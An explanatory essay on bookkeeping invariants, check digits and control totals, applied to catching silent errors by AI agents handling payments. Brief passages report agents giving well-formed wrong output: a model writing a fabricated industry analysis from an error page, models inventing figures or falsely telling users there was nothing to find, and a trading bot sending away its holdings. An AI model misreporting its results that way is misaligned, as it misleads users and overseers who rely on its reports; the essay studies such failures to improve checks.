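# Double-entry bookkeeping, check digits and control totals as precedents for catching silent errors with invariants

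## How redundancy makes a wrong entry visible

Double-entry bookkeeping, check digits and control totals are methods for finding clerical errors in records. In each, the record keeper writes down or calculates something the record does not strictly need, which gives two figures that ought to agree. If they disagree, somebody has to find out why. Bookkeepers worked this way for centuries before computers, and modern payment systems still do. Accountants have a long-settled list of the mistakes these methods miss, and it has become useful again now that companies let language models keep books and prepare payments.

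### One wrong payment

Suppose Northfield Timber invoices a customer for £540, and the customer's accounts clerk selects Northfield Tiles from the supplier list by mistake and pays it instead. Northfield Tiles is also a real supplier, so the bank moves the money and the clerk's screen shows a completed payment. The mistake comes out when Northfield Timber asks for its money, perhaps a month later. According to LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Directs Bank To Reverse Amount Inadvertently Transferred* (2026), a business sent ₹389,981 to a beneficiary whose name resembled the right one, and the court told ICICI Bank to reverse the transfer.

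An AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it act, could make the same payment. With access to the supplier list and the payment system, it searches the list for "Northfield", takes the top result, pays Northfield Tiles and reports that it has paid the invoice. The report would read the same if the money had gone to the right company.

Coupa, which sells purchasing and payment software, said in August 2026 that its agent had prepared 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks of live use. Those are the company's own figures. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a person or a separate system must approve the release before any money moves. In February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, which had more freedom, sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency, worth $441,000, to a social media user who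 had asked for a small donation. This account comes from the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor whose summaries are AI-generated. Blockchain transfers are irreversible, so no court could order a bank to send the money back.

Both Northfield payments are silent errors, meaning wrong results produced without a crash, a warning or a failed check. Whether an error is silent therefore depends partly on which checks exist. If the payment screen had required the tax number printed on the invoice and compared it with the one in the supplier list, the same wrong click would have caused a mismatch that stopped the payment.

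### Redundancy, invariants and the three controls

The bank does not need that tax number to move the money. Redundancy is recording more than the task needs so that somebody can compare two parts of a record. The comparison tests an invariant, which is a condition that must hold for any correct record. Here, the invariant is that the number on the invoice equals the number in the supplier list. Without redundancy, a checker has nothing to compare. If the ledger contained only "£540, Northfield Tiles", then £450 or Northfield Timber would look equally plausible.

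The most thorough form of redundancy is to do everything twice. When data was kept on punched cards, one operator typed a record onto a card and another retyped it on a verifying machine, which compared the keystrokes. This doubles the labour, while the three controls below give part of the same protection with much less work.

In double-entry bookkeeping, a bookkeeper records every transaction in at least two accounts, with debits in the left column and credits in the right, and total debits must equal total credits. When the customer pays Northfield £540, its bookkeeper debits that amount to the account for what it owes suppliers and credits the same amount to the account for its money in the bank. If the bookkeeper writes 540 on one side and 450 on the other, the totals no longer match.

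A check digit is an extra digit that the issuer of an account number calculates from the other digits by a fixed rule and adds to the end. A computer that later receives the number repeats the calculation, and if the result differs, somebody has probably mistyped the number. In October 2023 a woman in Hyderabad tried to repay her sister's loan, but a zero was missing from the account number on the transfer, and the bank sent 2.3 million rupees to a stranger's account in another state. The stranger reportedly withdrew 850,000 before the bank froze the rest, according to ETV Bharat's *Consumer Commission Holds SBI, Canara Bank Liable* (2026). Check digits are meant to catch such copying errors before money moves.

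A control total is a separately made count or sum used to check a batch of records. Before a clerk types in fifty paper invoices, a colleague adds up the amounts. Afterwards the computer adds up the amounts it has stored. If the clerk has skipped an invoice or entered one twice, the two sums will normally differ.

### A check computes one quantity

Each of these controls reduces a record to a single quantity and tests that quantity. An error that leaves the quantity unchanged goes undetected, however large it is and however often somebody repeats the test. Suppose somebody has added up a batch of three paper invoices beforehand and got £1,000.

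| | Correct entries | One wrong figure | Two offsetting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice 1 | 120 | 120 | 210 |
| Invoice 2 | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| Invoice 3 | 540 | 450 | 450 |
| Sum | 1,000 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Agrees with £1,000? | yes | no | yes |

If a clerk entering a batch of three amounts types 450 for 540, the batch comes up £90 short of its control total. If the clerk also types 210 for 120, the total is correct again, although two of the three entries are wrong. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the errors in the three amounts, the batch passes exactly when e₁ + e₂ + e₃ = 0. Accountants call errors that cancel like this compensating errors.

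A payment to the wrong supplier is simpler still, because every e is zero. The Northfield payment would pass all three controls. Debits equal credits at £540, the account number of Northfield Tiles has a valid check digit because it is a genuine account number, and the batch total is right because the amount is right.

A failed check doesn't show which figure is wrong. The 910 in the table shows only that the typed amounts and the earlier sum disagree. The colleague who added up the paper invoices could have made a mistake, so somebody has to go back to the invoices to find out.

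Testing each account separately can catch errors that cancel out in a total. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents earn and spend money. One test checked that the total money in the town equalled the sum of all balances. Another checked that the change in each agent's balance equalled its recorded receipts minus its recorded payments. If a bug moved 90 rupees from one agent to another without recording a transaction, the town's total would stay the same, but both agents' accounts would fail the second test. Both tests passed on all 91 runs, so the study shows how such checks work but gives no example of one catching an error.

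A check can also run without testing anything. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) describes a personal-assistant agent in which 67 automatic checks had been executing empty strings for months without anyone noticing. Wu responded by deliberately breaking the system to see whether each check went off. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) generalises the point to every method of checking agents, from rules applied to logs to estimates of rare failures, each of which observes a different part of what an agent did. Huang proposes a ledger that marks every requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed, so that there is at least a record of what remains unchecked.

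### Internal and external checks

An internal check tests whether a record is consistent with itself. Double entry and check digits are internal because a clerk can run both without consulting invoices, the bank or suppliers. *FinBalance* (2026), a test of language models on accounting tasks, includes an internal check that compares the balance sheet a model reports with the one its journal entries imply. The check is easy to run because it doesn't need the correct answers, but a model with wrong entries will pass if its balance sheet follows from them.

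An external check tests whether the record agrees with the world, usually by comparing it with a record that someone else keeps. Accountants call this comparison reconciliation. In a monthly bank reconciliation, for example, a bookkeeper compares the company's cash account with the bank's statement. The two often differ for innocent reasons. A supplier may not have deposited a cheque from the company yet, or the bank may have charged a fee that the company has not recorded, so the bookkeeper has to explain each difference before correcting anything.

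Regulators treat internal and external checks as complements. The *Payments and Electronic Money (Safeguarding) Instrument 2025* (2025), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets rules for firms that hold customers' money. It came into force on 7 May 2026 and defines internal and external reconciliations separately. According to the law firm Herrington Carmichael's *FCA reforms to the safeguarding regime for payments and e‑money firms*, firms must do at least one of each on every reconciliation day, which is roughly every working day, and the external one compares their balances with those of third parties such as banks. American auditors work to a similar principle. The PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the US, sets the standard on audit evidence in *AS 1105*. Under that standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable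 than evidence from inside the company alone.

A customer's clerk pays £540 to Northfield Tiles instead of Northfield Timber. Reconciling the customer's ledger with the bank statement finds no difference, because the bank followed the clerk's instruction and both records show the payment going to Northfield Tiles. The error shows up in Northfield Timber's records, where the invoice is still unpaid. An outside record helps only if its keeper knows the fact in question, and the bank never knew whom the customer meant to pay.

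### Two copies from one source

Comparing two records cannot reveal an error in a source they share. The two punched-card operators read from the same paper form. If one of them misreads or mistypes a figure, the machine finds the difference, but if the form itself is wrong, both type the wrong figure and the card passes. A control total has the same weakness when the computer calculates it from the amounts the clerk has already typed, because it will match the batch even if the clerk mistyped an amount.

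A second person checking a transaction can miss an error that shows up in the account balances. In April 2024 a Citigroup employee credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported, and a colleague assigned to check the transaction missed the mistake. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after posting, having noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) quotes the bank as saying that its controls had found the error "between two Citi ledger accounts" and that a payment of that size could never have left the bank. Citi did not confirm the amount. An error that big would distort almost any balance, so the episode is poor evidence of whether a similar check would catch a £540 mistake.

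Evidence can also lose its independence before it reaches the checker. A bank statement is outside evidence when the bank sends it directly to the auditor, but if the company downloads, stores and forwards it, the company could have altered it, by accident or deliberately. Amendments described in PCAOB (2025) require auditors to evaluate the reliability of external information that a company gives them in electronic form, including how the company received, maintained and processed it. This applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

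Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, measured how much independent evidence helps language models. They asked agents to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions, using an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. The researchers rigged the API to return wrong numbers in well-formed replies. Asking again didn't help, because the API returned the same wrong number each time. Seven models with no protection reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the rigged runs. Adding a separate model as a judge that could block suspicious answers reduced this only to 70.8%, because the judge received the same plausible number.

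The researchers then gave the judge the results of extra queries built on an invariant. For any conditions A and B, the number of records meeting A and B, plus the number meeting A but not B, must equal the number meeting A. Suppose a catalogue holds 100 human samples, 30 of them from the liver. The three answers should be 30, 70 and 100. If the server ignores the tissue condition, it returns 100 each time. No single reply looks odd, but 100 + 100 does not equal 100. With this evidence, the blocking judge left 6.1% of answers wrong. The extra queries go to the same server, so this is still an internal check, and Dip and colleagues acknowledge that the check will miss a fault that keeps the equation true. For example, if somebody had labelled a kidney sample as liver, the answers would be 31, 69 and 100, which still add up.

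### Why language models bring the subject back

Language models produce well-formed wrong output. A conventional program often stops when it receives an error message instead of data, but a language model can carry on and write something that fits. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug stored an error page where a model expected news, and the model wrote an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu documented 22 incidents in eight weeks, and people reading the output noticed roughly 70% of the silent failures. That share may not be representative, because Wu studied a single system and included only incidents that its automatic indicators had missed.

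*MAESTRO* (2026) also found that 75.17% of failures in its multi-agent tests were silent and were found only when somebody inspected the output by hand, though the models included GPT-4o-mini, which is now old. *SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026) tested twelve models on ordinary tasks using commercial APIs that return an empty but successful-looking reply when they do not recognise a request. The models detected the failure in 12% of cases and repaired it in none. In 41% they wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find, and in another 12% they invented a figure.

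Li and Guo also found that whether an API failed silently depended largely on whether a machine could test its rules for acceptable requests. When a machine could test the rule, the API reported an error for all 111 bad requests. When the rule existed only as a sentence in the documentation, 44 of 61 bad requests failed silently. When they moved the list of accepted terms from the documentation into the machine-readable definition, silent failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89.

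## Double-entry bookkeeping and the errors a trial balance cannot show

Testing whether debits equal credits takes only addition, and Italian merchants were doing it by hand more than five hundred years ago. The usual test is the trial balance, in which a bookkeeper lists all account balances and checks whether total debits equal total credits. It reliably catches some mistakes and never catches others, and simple algebra is enough to determine which.

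### Genoa, Florence and Pacioli

The city government of Genoa kept its treasury accounts in double entry in 1340, the oldest known use of the method in public accounting according to Musei di Genova's *The First Ledger Book of Saint George*. Historians took the register for the oldest example of any kind until they recognised double entry in two Florentine ledgers from 1296 and 1299. Sangster, in *The emergence of double entry bookkeeping*, goes back further, to four surviving pages of a ledger that Florentine bankers kept at a fair in Bologna in 1211. The bankers could settle a debt between two customers by writing the amount in both customers' accounts, and one of the credits ends with a note that the matching debit is above it on the page. Sangster thinks moneychangers took up this practice because good coin was scarce, people traded on credit, and lenders needed records that would serve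 as evidence under several systems of law. If he is right, catching arithmetical errors was at first a side effect.

Luca Pacioli, a mathematician, published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494, in his *Summa de arithmetica*. To close a ledger, his merchant writes every debit total on the left of a sheet and every credit total on the right, and adds up each column. If the sums differ, there is a mistake in the ledger, and Pacioli tells the merchant to find it with the intelligence God has given him. If the sums are equal, the merchant may conclude that he has kept the ledger properly. However, equal sums do not prove that the ledger is right, because some kinds of mistake leave them equal. Accounting textbooks now list these.

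### A shop's first month

Suppose a woman opens a stationery shop in March and keeps her own books. She has five transactions that month and writes a journal entry for each. A journal entry lists the accounts a transaction affects, the amounts, and whether each amount is a debit or a credit.

| | What happened | Debit | Credit | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner pays her savings into the shop's bank account | Bank | Capital | £5,000 |
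| 2 | The shop buys notebooks from Calder Paper, to pay for later | Purchases | Calder Paper | £1,400 |
| 3 | The shop buys a till | Equipment | Bank | £600 |
| 4 | Customers pay for goods by card | Bank | Sales | £2,150 |
| 5 | The shop pays its rent | Rent | Bank | £720 |

By convention, accounts for what a business owns or spends normally have debit balances, and accounts for what it owes or earns normally have credit balances. Capital is the owner's stake, which counts as something the business owes her. The Purchases account records the cost of goods bought for resale, and the Calder Paper account records what the shop owes that supplier.

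The owner then copies each entry into the ledger, which has a page for every account. Bookkeepers call this posting. Only the Bank account has more than one amount on its page.

| Bank: debits | | Bank: credits | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's savings | 5,000 | Till | 600 |
| Card sales | 2,150 | Rent | 720 |
| Total | 7,150 | Total | 1,320 |

The debit balance is 7,150 − 1,320 = 5,830. Each of the other six accounts has a single amount, so the trial balance at the end of March looks like this.

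| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 5,830 | |
| Purchases | 1,400 | |
| Equipment | 600 | |
| Rent | 720 | |
| Capital | | 5,000 |
| Calder Paper | | 1,400 |
| Sales | | 2,150 |
| Total | 8,550 | 8,550 |

If the shop has sold all the notebooks, its profit for the month is 2,150 − 1,400 − 720 = £30, before any allowance for wear on the till.

### The algebra of a balanced ledger

If debits are positive numbers and credits are negative, each journal entry is a vector, a row of numbers with one position for each account.

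| Entry | Bank | Purchases | Equipment | Rent | Capital | Calder Paper | Sales | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −600 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2,150 | 0 |
| 5 | −720 | 0 | 0 | 720 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balance | 5,830 | 1,400 | 600 | 720 | −5,000 | −1,400 | −2,150 | 0 |

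Every row sums to zero because the bookkeeper debits and credits the same amount. The balances are the column sums, and the grid has the same total whether it is added by rows or by columns, so the balances also sum to zero. The positive balances make up the debit column of the trial balance and the negative ones make up the credit column, so both columns total £8,550.

Ellerman (2014), in *On Double-Entry Bookkeeping*, puts the argument in a general form that needs no negative numbers. He writes an account as a pair, [debits // credits], and adds two accounts by adding debits to debits and credits to credits. Two pairs [x // y] and [w // z] are equal if x + z = y + w. The shop's bank account, [7,150 // 1,320], therefore equals [5,830 // 0], because 7,150 + 0 = 1,320 + 5,830. A balanced ledger adds up to a pair equal to [0 // 0], and so does every correct journal entry. A balanced ledger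 therefore stays balanced if and only if the new postings sum to zero. If a ledger balanced on Friday and fails on Monday, the bookkeeper has either posted something in between that does not sum to zero or added up wrongly. She can start by checking the postings since Friday, which is a good reason to draw up trial balances often.

Ellerman also argues that textbooks misunderstand the word "double". They usually say it means that every transaction affects at least two accounts, but this follows from using any equation, since changing only one term breaks it, whatever the notation. He takes it to refer to the two-sided account. Signed numbers and pairs give the same balances, and he points out that accounting software can show debits and credits on screen while storing signed numbers in memory. For catching errors, the notation matters less than the redundancy of having the amount in two places.

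Now let *b* be the correct balances and *r* the balances the bookkeeper has actually written down. The error vector *e* is the difference between them, r − b, with one position for each account. Adding up all the positions gives

sum(r) = sum(b) + sum(e) = 0 + sum(e)

so the trial balance fails exactly when the errors do not sum to zero. If the owner copies the £1,400 for notebooks into Purchases as £1,040, the error vector has −360 in that position and zeros elsewhere. The debits come to £8,190 and the credits to £8,550.

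The £360 difference shows that something is wrong, but not where. The trial balance is one equation, and an error of −£360 in any of the seven accounts would break it in the same way. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000), in *Inferring Transactions from Financial Statements*, proved that the balances provide no further test if the accounts are connected, meaning that a bookkeeper could get from any account to any other by following transactions. A test gives each account a weight so that the weighted sum of the balances is zero whatever the transaction amounts were. In a connected ledger, this works only if all the weights are equal, which gives the trial balance again.

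The shop's ledger is not connected yet, because the shop hasn't paid its supplier. Bank, Equipment, Rent, Capital and Sales are linked to one another, but Purchases and Calder Paper are linked only to each other. For now, the owner can use a second test, because Purchases must equal what she owes Calder Paper. If Purchases shows 1,040, this test fails too, and she has only two pages to check. When she pays Calder Paper from the bank, the two groups join and the second test stops working.

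Correct balances don't guarantee correct transactions either. Arya and colleagues describe a firm with seven kinds of transaction and six accounts. Its sales are 10 and the goods it sold cost 5. It could have bought stock for 8 and equipment for 9, spent 1 on general expenses, and written off 3 for wear on the equipment, adding 1 of that to the cost of stock and 2 to expenses. It could equally have bought stock for 9 and equipment for 6, spent 3 on general expenses and written off nothing. Either way, cash falls by 8, stock rises by 4, equipment rises by 6 and expenses are 3. With n kinds of transaction and m connected accounts, there are n − m + 1 independent ways to change the transactions without changing any balance, or two here. A mistake of this kind would pass every test on the balances, because the balances would be right.

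### Seven errors that leave the totals equal

Seven kinds of error produce a non-zero error vector that still sums to zero. The table shows the effect of each separately on the shop's March ledger, with a copying error on one side included for comparison.

| Error | What the bookkeeper does | Debits | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out the Calder Paper invoice | 7,150 | 7,150 |
| Duplication | Enters the Calder Paper invoice twice | 9,950 | 9,950 |
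| Commission | Credits the £1,400 to another supplier, Calder Pens | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Principle | Debits the till to Repairs, an expense account | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Original entry | Enters the invoice as £1,040 on both sides | 8,190 | 8,190 |
| Complete reversal | Debits Bank and credits Rent with the £720 | 9,270 | 9,270 |
| Compensating errors | Posts the rent as £820 in Rent and the sales as £2,250 in Sales | 8,650 | 8,650 |
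| Slip on one side | Posts £1,040 in Purchases and £1,400 in Calder Paper | 8,190 | 8,550 |

Each correct entry sums to zero, so omitting or duplicating one leaves the total at zero. If the invoice is left out, the profit for March looks like £1,430 instead of £30, and the owner does not know that she owes £1,400. If it is entered twice, she appears to have lost £1,370 and may pay Calder Paper twice.

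In an error of commission, the bookkeeper uses the wrong account of the right kind. If a £1,400 purchase from Calder Paper is credited to Calder Pens, the shop's total debt to suppliers is correct, but the ledger shows £1,400 owing to Calder Pens and nothing owing to Calder Paper. In an error of original entry, the bookkeeper enters the same wrong amount on both sides. A bookkeeper who misreads £1,400 on the invoice as £1,040 debits Purchases and credits Calder Paper with £1,040.

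All four mistakes involve the same invoice, and one outside record would expose any of them. If Calder Paper sends the shop a month-end statement showing £1,400 due, the owner can compare it with her Calder Paper account. That account would show zero after an omission or an error of commission, £2,800 after a duplication and £1,040 after the misreading.

In a complete reversal, the bookkeeper uses the right accounts and amount but swaps the debit and credit. The shop's bank balance becomes £7,270 instead of £5,830, a difference of twice the rent. Comparing the ledger with the bank's statement would reveal the discrepancy. Rent also ends up with a credit balance of £720, as if the landlord had paid the shop. A bookkeeper reading the trial balance might notice that this balance is on an unexpected side, even though the totals agree. But if the shop had already paid rent correctly in January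 and February, reversing the March payment would leave Rent with a debit balance of £720, which looks normal.

The compensating errors in the table overstate Rent on the debit side and Sales on the credit side by £100 each, so they cancel, as two wrong amounts in a batch can. Two unrelated slips of exactly the same size are unlikely in a small ledger, but someone who knows about the first error can make the second deliberately.

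An error of principle records a transaction in the wrong kind of account. The till should last for years, so it belongs in Equipment, as something the shop owns. If the owner debits it to Repairs, the shop's £30 profit becomes a £570 loss. WorldCom did the opposite when it recorded running costs as assets and reported higher profits. Checking the bank statement or asking the seller of the till would not reveal the error, because the shop really did pay £600. Finding it takes somebody who knows what the £600 bought and what the accounting rules say about it.

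The last row of the table and the error of original entry contain the same transposition, a swap of two digits. Whether the trial balance shows it depends on when it happens. If the owner misreads the invoice while writing the journal entry, the wrong figure goes to both accounts and the totals still agree. If she writes the journal entry correctly but swaps the digits while posting to Purchases, only that account is wrong and the totals differ by £360.

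Accounting software usually writes one amount to both sides and rejects an entry whose sides differ. This prevents most posting slips, which are the errors a trial balance is good at finding. A user can still mistype an amount, but the same wrong amount then appears on both sides, as an error of original entry. Because the program enforces the rule before an entry reaches the ledger, the trial balance will agree almost whatever a user or an AI agent enters. It can still reveal a fault in the program or damage to the stored data.

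### Checking the balances against the journal

A bookkeeper who still has the journal can work out what each balance should be and compare it with the one in the ledger. *Double Entry Bookkeeping and Error Correction* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 1996) studies this test using coding theory, the mathematics of detecting and correcting errors in transmitted data. The paper uses plus and minus for increases and decreases instead of debits and credits, but the same reasoning applies to the shop's books.

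Suppose exactly one figure is wrong, either a balance in the ledger or an amount in the journal. The owner recalculates all seven balances from the journal and compares them with the ledger. If the ledger has Rent at £270 instead of £720, only Rent disagrees, by £450, so that balance is wrong. If the balances are right but the journal records the rent payment as £270, Rent and Bank each disagree by £450. Every journal amount goes to two accounts, so two disagreements mean the error is in the journal, and only the rent payment connects Rent and Bank. In both cases she knows which figure is wrong and by how much, so she can correct it.

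Arya and colleagues proved that this always works for a single error, and that the test always detects two errors, as long as no two kinds of transaction use the same pair of accounts. In one of their examples, cash is 40 instead of 50 and equipment is 90 instead of 80. The balance sheet balances, but comparing each account with the transactions shows a difference of 10 in both. The test cannot distinguish two wrong balances from a single wrong amount for buying equipment, because either could produce these differences.

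Comparing the ledger with the journal does not catch an error that appears in both. If a bookkeeper misreads the invoice for a credit sale and enters it in the journal as 10 too much, the sales account and the customer's account will also be 10 too high, and everything will agree. This is an error of original entry, in which a single misreading produces all three wrong figures. The comparison is therefore a good test of posting and addition, but it cannot show whether the journal itself is right. It also misses errors of commission or principle in the journal.

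The 1996 paper also bears on how many accounts a business should have. In a longer example, someone records cash sales of $1,700 instead of $1,500. The test shows that one transaction is wrong by $200 but not whether it is the sales, an issue of shares or a dividend, because the company records all three in cash and in a single account for shareholders' equity. With separate accounts for shares and dividends, the test identifies the sales figure as the error. Splitting accounts also gives a bookkeeper more accounts of the same kind to confuse, a drawback the paper does not discuss.

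### Searching for a difference

Bookkeepers did this work on paper, in ledgers with hundreds of accounts. To avoid rechecking every entry, they looked for clues in the size of the difference between total debits and total credits.

The size of the difference can help locate the error. If the shop owner credits Bank with the rent but forgets to debit Rent, the debits come to £7,830 and the credits to £8,550. The difference is £720, so she looks for a transaction of that amount and checks whether she recorded it in both accounts.

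Another number to look for is half the difference. Suppose she credits Bank correctly but also puts the £720 on the credit side of Rent. The debits come to £7,830 and the credits to £9,270, a difference of £1,440. An amount on the wrong side counts twice, because it is missing from one column and extra in the other, so she halves the difference and looks for £720. This works only if she has put one side of the entry in the wrong column. If she has swapped both sides, the totals still agree.

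The best-known clue is divisibility by 9, which suggests a transposition. Take two neighbouring digits, a and b, and let p be the value of b's position, such as 1, 10 or 100. Together the digits are worth (10a + b)p. If the clerk swaps them, they are worth (10b + a)p. The difference is

(10a + b)p − (10b + a)p = 9(a − b)p

which is always a multiple of 9. For 1,400 and 1,040, a is 4, b is 0 and p is 10, so the difference is 9 × 4 × 10 = 360. Digits further apart give a multiple of 9 as well, because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9. A missing zero does the same, since 720 written as 72 is wrong by 648, or 9 × 72.

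Dividing 360 by 9 gives 40, so if the cause is a swap of neighbouring digits, they are the hundreds and tens digits of some amount and they differ by 4. Two of the shop's amounts fit, 1,400 and 2,150. The debits are £360 short, so either a debit is too low or a credit is too high. The owner should therefore check for a debit of 1,400 copied as 1,040 in Purchases or a credit of 2,150 copied as 2,510 in Sales.

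The test can mislead in both directions. About one whole number in nine is divisible by 9, so some differences pass by chance. The £720 difference from the forgotten debit to Rent passes because 720 = 9 × 80, which could send a clerk looking for swapped digits that don't exist. The clerk could rule out a swap because the hundreds and tens digits would have to differ by 8, and no amount in the ledger has such digits. There is also no amount of £800 that could have lost a zero. A transposition can also go undetected when there is a second mistake. If the owner copies 1,400 as 1,040 in Purchases and enters the rent as £620 instead of £720, the debits are short by £460, which isn't divisible by 9.

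When there are no clues left, somebody has to compare every entry. In Pacioli's procedure, a helper holds the journal and calls out the pages where each entry should appear, while the merchant finds it in the ledger and checks the amount. Both mark the entry, and neither may make a mark without the other. At the end, an unmarked entry in the ledger is extra, and a journal entry with no match in the ledger was not posted. The procedure finds omissions and duplications in posting, which the totals cannot show. Before they check the ledger, Pacioli has merchants compare the journal in the same way with the memorandum book, in which they first write down each day's business. Neither comparison can find a sale that nobody wrote down.

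### Suspense accounts

A bookkeeper who has to produce accounts before finding a mistake can open a suspense account, a temporary account that holds the unexplained difference. With Purchases at £1,040 instead of £1,400, the shop's debits are £360 short, so the owner debits £360 to Suspense and both columns come to £8,550. When she finds the error, she debits £360 to Purchases and credits £360 to Suspense. This returns Purchases to £1,400 and Suspense to zero, and the correction is itself a balanced entry.

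The £360 in Suspense is a plug, an entry with no transaction behind it, made only to remove a difference. It does little harm while it is labelled separately and somebody is looking for the cause. But the plug makes the trial balance agree, so only the Suspense line now shows that there was a difference. A bookkeeper who moved the £360 into general expenses would remove that evidence as well.

The balance of a suspense account is also a poor guide to how much is wrong, because it is a net figure. A debit of £360 might come from one error of £360, or from a missing debit of £5,000 and a missing credit of £4,640. In the second case, a manager who dismisses the balance as too small to matter ignores two serious errors. The seven kinds of error in the table never reach a suspense account, because they leave the trial balance totals equal.

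Banks and brokers use a related device, the error account, for trades they cannot post yet because a detail such as the account number or name does not match. Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank, hid his losses in a poorly monitored error account while placing ever larger trades to win the money back. He lost more than £800 million and the bank collapsed. An account for unexplained items is safe only if someone other than its user requires an explanation for each item.

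### Citigroup's $81 trillion

Citigroup's credit of $81 trillion instead of $280 shows that a real error can be hard to fit into the textbook list. CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, which relied on the Financial Times, reports that a payments employee and a second worker missed the mistake before the bank cleared the transaction for processing the next day. After a third employee found it, the bank took several hours to reverse it. No money left Citigroup, and the bank reported the error as a "near miss" to two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Gulf News' *Citi accidentally credits client account with $81 trillion* reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year.

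The third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, but debits may still have equalled credits. If somebody entered $81 trillion once and the software wrote it to both accounts, it was an error of original entry and the totals still agreed. The employee would then have caught it by seeing an implausible balance. If the other account received the correct $280, debits and credits differed by almost $81 trillion, and comparing the totals would have been enough to reveal the error. The bank's statement that it found the error between two of its ledger accounts is consistent with either case.

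In the same statement, which Boing Boing (2025) quotes, the bank credits the discovery to "detective controls". These controls catch errors after they happen. The wrong balance stayed in the customer's account for hours before the bank reversed it, and meanwhile the bank relied on what it calls preventative controls to stop any of the money from leaving.

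## Check digits from Luhn to Damm

Payments and ledgers also contain account numbers, card numbers and other identifiers. Nobody has a reason to add these up, so a trial balance cannot show that somebody has copied one wrongly, but a check digit can. The various rules for calculating check digits catch different errors, so a designer needs to know which errors people make.

### How people miscopy numbers

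In his doctoral thesis, *Error detecting decimal codes*, Verhoeff (1969) analysed mistakes people had made with account numbers in everyday business. Two clearing houses, one run by the Dutch postal service and one by the city of Amsterdam, gave him samples. The main sample had 22,733 pairs, each with a correct number and the wrong number used in its place. His detailed count covered the 12,112 pairs in which both numbers had six digits.

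| Error | Example | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | 4 becomes 7 | 9,574 | 79.0% |
| Adjacent transposition | 48 becomes 84 | 1,237 | 10.2% |
| Jump transposition | 482 becomes 284 | 99 | 0.8% |
| Twin error | 44 becomes 77 | 67 | 0.6% |
| Phonetic error | 13 becomes 30 | 59 | 0.5% |
| Jump twin error | 484 becomes 787 | 35 | 0.3% |
| Other errors in two digits | | 373 | 3.1% |
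| Three or more wrong digits | | 668 | 5.5% |

Phonetic errors come from words that sound alike, such as "thirteen" and "thirty". In Dutch, the words for 18 and 80 begin with different sounds, and only one of the 59 phonetic errors involved that pair. People also confused some digits much more often than others, writing 3 for 5 in 431 cases but 7 for 0 in only four. The last digit was wrong about four times as often as the first. Verhoeff suggests this may be because a typist has to remember it longest.

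These shares describe one numbering system, and a few busy accounts can dominate such a sample. One pair with several incorrect digits appeared 89 times. The six-digit group also leaves out 5,342 pairs of numbers with different lengths, including 2,343 in which somebody had dropped a digit. People dropped zeros most often, but Verhoeff distrusted this finding because clearing houses tended to give round numbers to important customers such as tax collectors.

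Across Verhoeff's samples and the earlier studies he cites, single wrong digits made up between 60% and 95% of errors, and errors in two digits between 10% and 20%. Single wrong digits were the largest class every time, so that ranking is much more reliable than the exact percentages. The online mathematics magazine Plus later gave figures of 79.1% for single errors, 10.2% for adjacent transpositions, 0.8% for jump transpositions and 0.5% for twin errors, crediting them to "one study". These match Verhoeff's figures so closely that they are almost certainly his count again, not independent support.

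### Luhn's method

Hans Peter Luhn, a scientist at IBM, patented his method in 1960, and most payment cards still use it. To find the check digit for 7992739871, you double every other digit, starting with the last, and subtract 9 from any result above 9. You then add these results to the digits you didn't double, which gives 67. The check digit is 3 because it brings the total to 70, the next multiple of 10.

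| Digit | 7 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling every other digit | 7 | 18 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| After subtracting 9 where needed | 7 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The bottom row adds up to 67. The check digit is the digit that brings the total to a multiple of 10, which here is 3, so the full number is 79927398713. A computer that receives this number doubles the same digits, adds the 3 without doubling it, and gets 70. If a clerk types 79927398413 instead, with a 4 in place of the last 7, the total is 67 and the number fails the check.

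The check uses only the last digit of the total, which is the remainder after dividing by 10 (the total modulo 10). Whether the check can distinguish two errors therefore depends on the last digit of what each pair of digits contributes to the total. D(x) denotes the value of a digit x after doubling it and, if the result exceeds 9, subtracting 9.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
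| D(x) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
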